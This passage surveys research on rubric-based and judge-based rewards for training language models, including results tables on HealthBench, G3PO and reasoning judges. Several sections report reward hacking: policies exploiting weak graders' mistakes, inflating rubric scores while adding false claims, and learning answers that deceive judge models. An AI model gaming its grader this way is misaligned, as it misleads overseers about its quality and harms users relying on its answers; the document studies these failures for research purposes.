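A labeller might prefer A for its clear wording, and the reward model would learn only that A won. A labeller who noticed that A lacks the warning would choose B, but the label would be the same if B had won because of its layout. The rubric scores B 0.19 higher, records the reason, and shows that both answers are incomplete.

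However, the size of that lead depends on the weights. If the kidney and plain-language criteria swapped weights, A would win by 0.64 to 0.61. The lead also doesn't measure how much anyone cares about the difference, unlike the amounts that labellers said they would pay for a better answer.

### Results from rubric training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts, about 20,000 of each. They compared rewards based on rubrics with scores from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over training without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. General criteria applied to every prompt, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

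In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

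Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the result from the judge's score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones, so experts may only need to supply good reference answers.

The HealthBench gains may come partly from how the benchmark is graded. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would have scored well. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this objection because the questions are multiple-choice, but the gain there was much smaller.

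### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. As a check, a panel of three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of each.

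Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

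Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with gpt-oss-120b it kept rising.

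A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In the ibuprofen example, an answer could meet all five criteria and score a perfect 1 while recommending a dangerous dose.

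Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This decline didn't show up in the HealthBench score, probably because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including things. No people rated the answers, so the size of the decline depends on the judgement of language models.

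### Changing the reward during training

The obvious fix is to add criteria for errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores every attempt at a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This makes the reward less predictable for a fixed template that satisfies the full rubric.

*RARE* (2026) points out that fixed rubrics also become less informative as the policy improves. If all 16 attempts meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the average. Some methods therefore write new criteria during training, based on differences between the policy's recent answers. Others derive criteria from pairs in which people preferred one answer, and discard any criterion that favors the rejected answer. Human comparisons then help to build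 the rubric instead of training a reward model.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI agent revise the whole reward system, including how the judge scores answers and how the scores are combined. The policy trained this way scored 2.1 points higher than the original policy in writing and 4.8 points higher in role-play. Even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable when fixed.

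Developers can also try to stop training before the damage starts. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Within each run, changes in the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method needs no outside judge during training, but it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

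### Judges with principles and judges that reason

Good conduct is hard to turn into a separate checklist for every prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, instead uses a fixed set of written principles. A language model compares two answers against a principle, for example by choosing the less harmful one, and its choices train a reward model. The language model has to interpret the principles people have chosen in each case, so if it mistakes an evasive answer for a harmless one, the policy will learn to be evasive.

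A judge might apply such rules better if it reasoned before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b as the standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9 under written rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained with GRPO on the reward

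1 − (predicted score − actual score)² / 81

so a prediction that was three points off earned 0.89. This makes judging itself a task that a program can check.

Direct judges and reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects in training. Policies trained with direct judges over-optimised, so their training scores rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters worked better than a direct judge with 14 billion. Giving the direct judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't make them as effective as the reasoning judges.

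The high scores were misleading because the policies had learned to write answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b, even though its instructions included a rule meant to prevent this. The same answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the default judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. A policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above far stronger models. Reasoning seems to have removed many of the small judge's own errors, so the policy exploited the errors that the small judge shared with the larger model. Someone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem, but another automatic benchmark might not have revealed it.

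### Measurements chosen for each user

All these judges assess an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward instead combines measurements taken after someone has acted, and the weight of each measurement changes with the user's satisfaction.

Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend one of two plans. Plan A raises the user's daily steps by 40% and cuts sleep by 20%. Plan B raises steps by 15% and sleep by 5%. If steps have a weight of 0.7 and sleep 0.3, plan A scores 22 and plan B scores 12. The user complains of tiredness, and the system swaps the weights. Plan A now scores −2 and plan B scores 8. One complaint has changed how the system scores every later measurement, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to have a large effect.

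The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiment. A policy could game the measurements, for example by drilling the user on exam questions when the user wants to learn Spanish. It could also keep the user satisfied while the measurements miss something important. Simulated hindsight avoids the wait for real measurements but depends on an accurate simulation.

### Putting correctness first

Many tasks are partly checkable. A medical question, for example, may have one right diagnosis and many explanations of differing quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training similarly used rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts and learned preference rewards for general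 ones.

It is harder to combine two rewards for the same answer. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = α · correctness + (1 − α) · quality score

If both parts run from 0 to 1, α has to be above 0.5 to guarantee that every correct attempt beats every wrong one. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, remove the need to choose a weight. Their method ranks attempts by correctness and uses the quality score only to order attempts with the same result. An attempt's advantage then depends on its rank:

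A = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of attempts. The best attempt gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Ties share their average rank.

The table compares this with GRPO on a weighted sum with α = 0.4.

| Attempt | Quality score | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | G3PO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well explained | 0.90 | 0.94 | +1.44 | +2.00 |
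| Correct, badly explained | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.12 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, well explained | 0.95 | 0.57 | +0.06 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, badly explained | 0.30 | 0.18 | −1.38 | −2.00 |

With the weighted sum, training makes the well-explained wrong attempt more likely and the badly explained correct one less likely. G3PO does the opposite.

Pronesti and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their quality score came from a process reward model, so it measured the quality of the reasoning rather than general style.

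| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 37.4% |
| Quality score only, by rank | 37.1% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.8 | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

G3PO also beat GRPO on correctness alone in medical reasoning, by 65.2% to 62.7%, and in judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, by 59.5% to 57.7%. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gains to giving correctness strict priority. But a weight of 0.8 already puts every correct attempt first, so priority can't explain the last 2.6 points in mathematics. The even spacing of ranks may help, or the difference may be partly luck, since each method had only one run in mathematics.

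When training ran three times as long, both methods inflated the quality score. With GRPO on the summed rewards, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, answers grew from 410 to 981 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With G3PO, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

G3PO can't correct the checker's errors. If the checker rejects a correct attempt, even a perfect quality score can't lift it above an attempt that the checker accepts. G3PO can also reinforce wrong attempts on problems that the policy never solves. If all eight attempts fail, only the quality score separates them, and the highest-scoring one gets an advantage of +2, as much as a correct attempt could get. The policy would learn nothing from such a group under GRPO with a correctness reward, which may be safer.

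Other developers put correctness first with a gate, which withholds part of the reward until an answer passes a basic test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this once a policy has started to game a mixed reward. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) applies gates in order to open-ended tasks, checking first whether the answer is valid and then how fully it does the task. It also links each failure to the part of the answer that caused it, so training can target that part. Most rubric training, by contrast, combines the separate verdicts into one number before the policy learns from them.

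### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers would need fewer of these judges if training on mathematics and code also improved essays and advice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. These findings about performance don't directly show how training on checkable tasks affects open-ended work. The gap could grow even if that training improved both kinds of work, as long as it improved checkable work faster.

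The stage that trained DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tasks greatly improved its mathematics but barely changed its scores on preference tests, so that training did little for the qualities those tests measure.

Pronesti and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They took policies trained on multiple-choice medical questions and had them write open-ended answers to 2,242 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against rubrics. The G3PO policy scored 48.1% and the GRPO policy 45.4%, so G3PO kept its advantage on the open-ended task. But Pronesti and colleagues don't report a score for the untrained model, so the result doesn't show how much either kind of training helped.

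The ability to judge answers may carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones more easily than the ability to write them. Aggarwal and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train a language model to reason about answers and compare them, then used its comparisons to train other models. Training with this judge worked better than RLHF with an ordinary reward model on instruction-following tasks that no program can check, and better than rule-based checking on mathematics and physics. A judge trained on the current policy's answers also did better than gpt-oss-120b, a larger model without that training. Checkable tasks can help with uncheckable ones by producing a better judge, although the policy may still learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly prefers.
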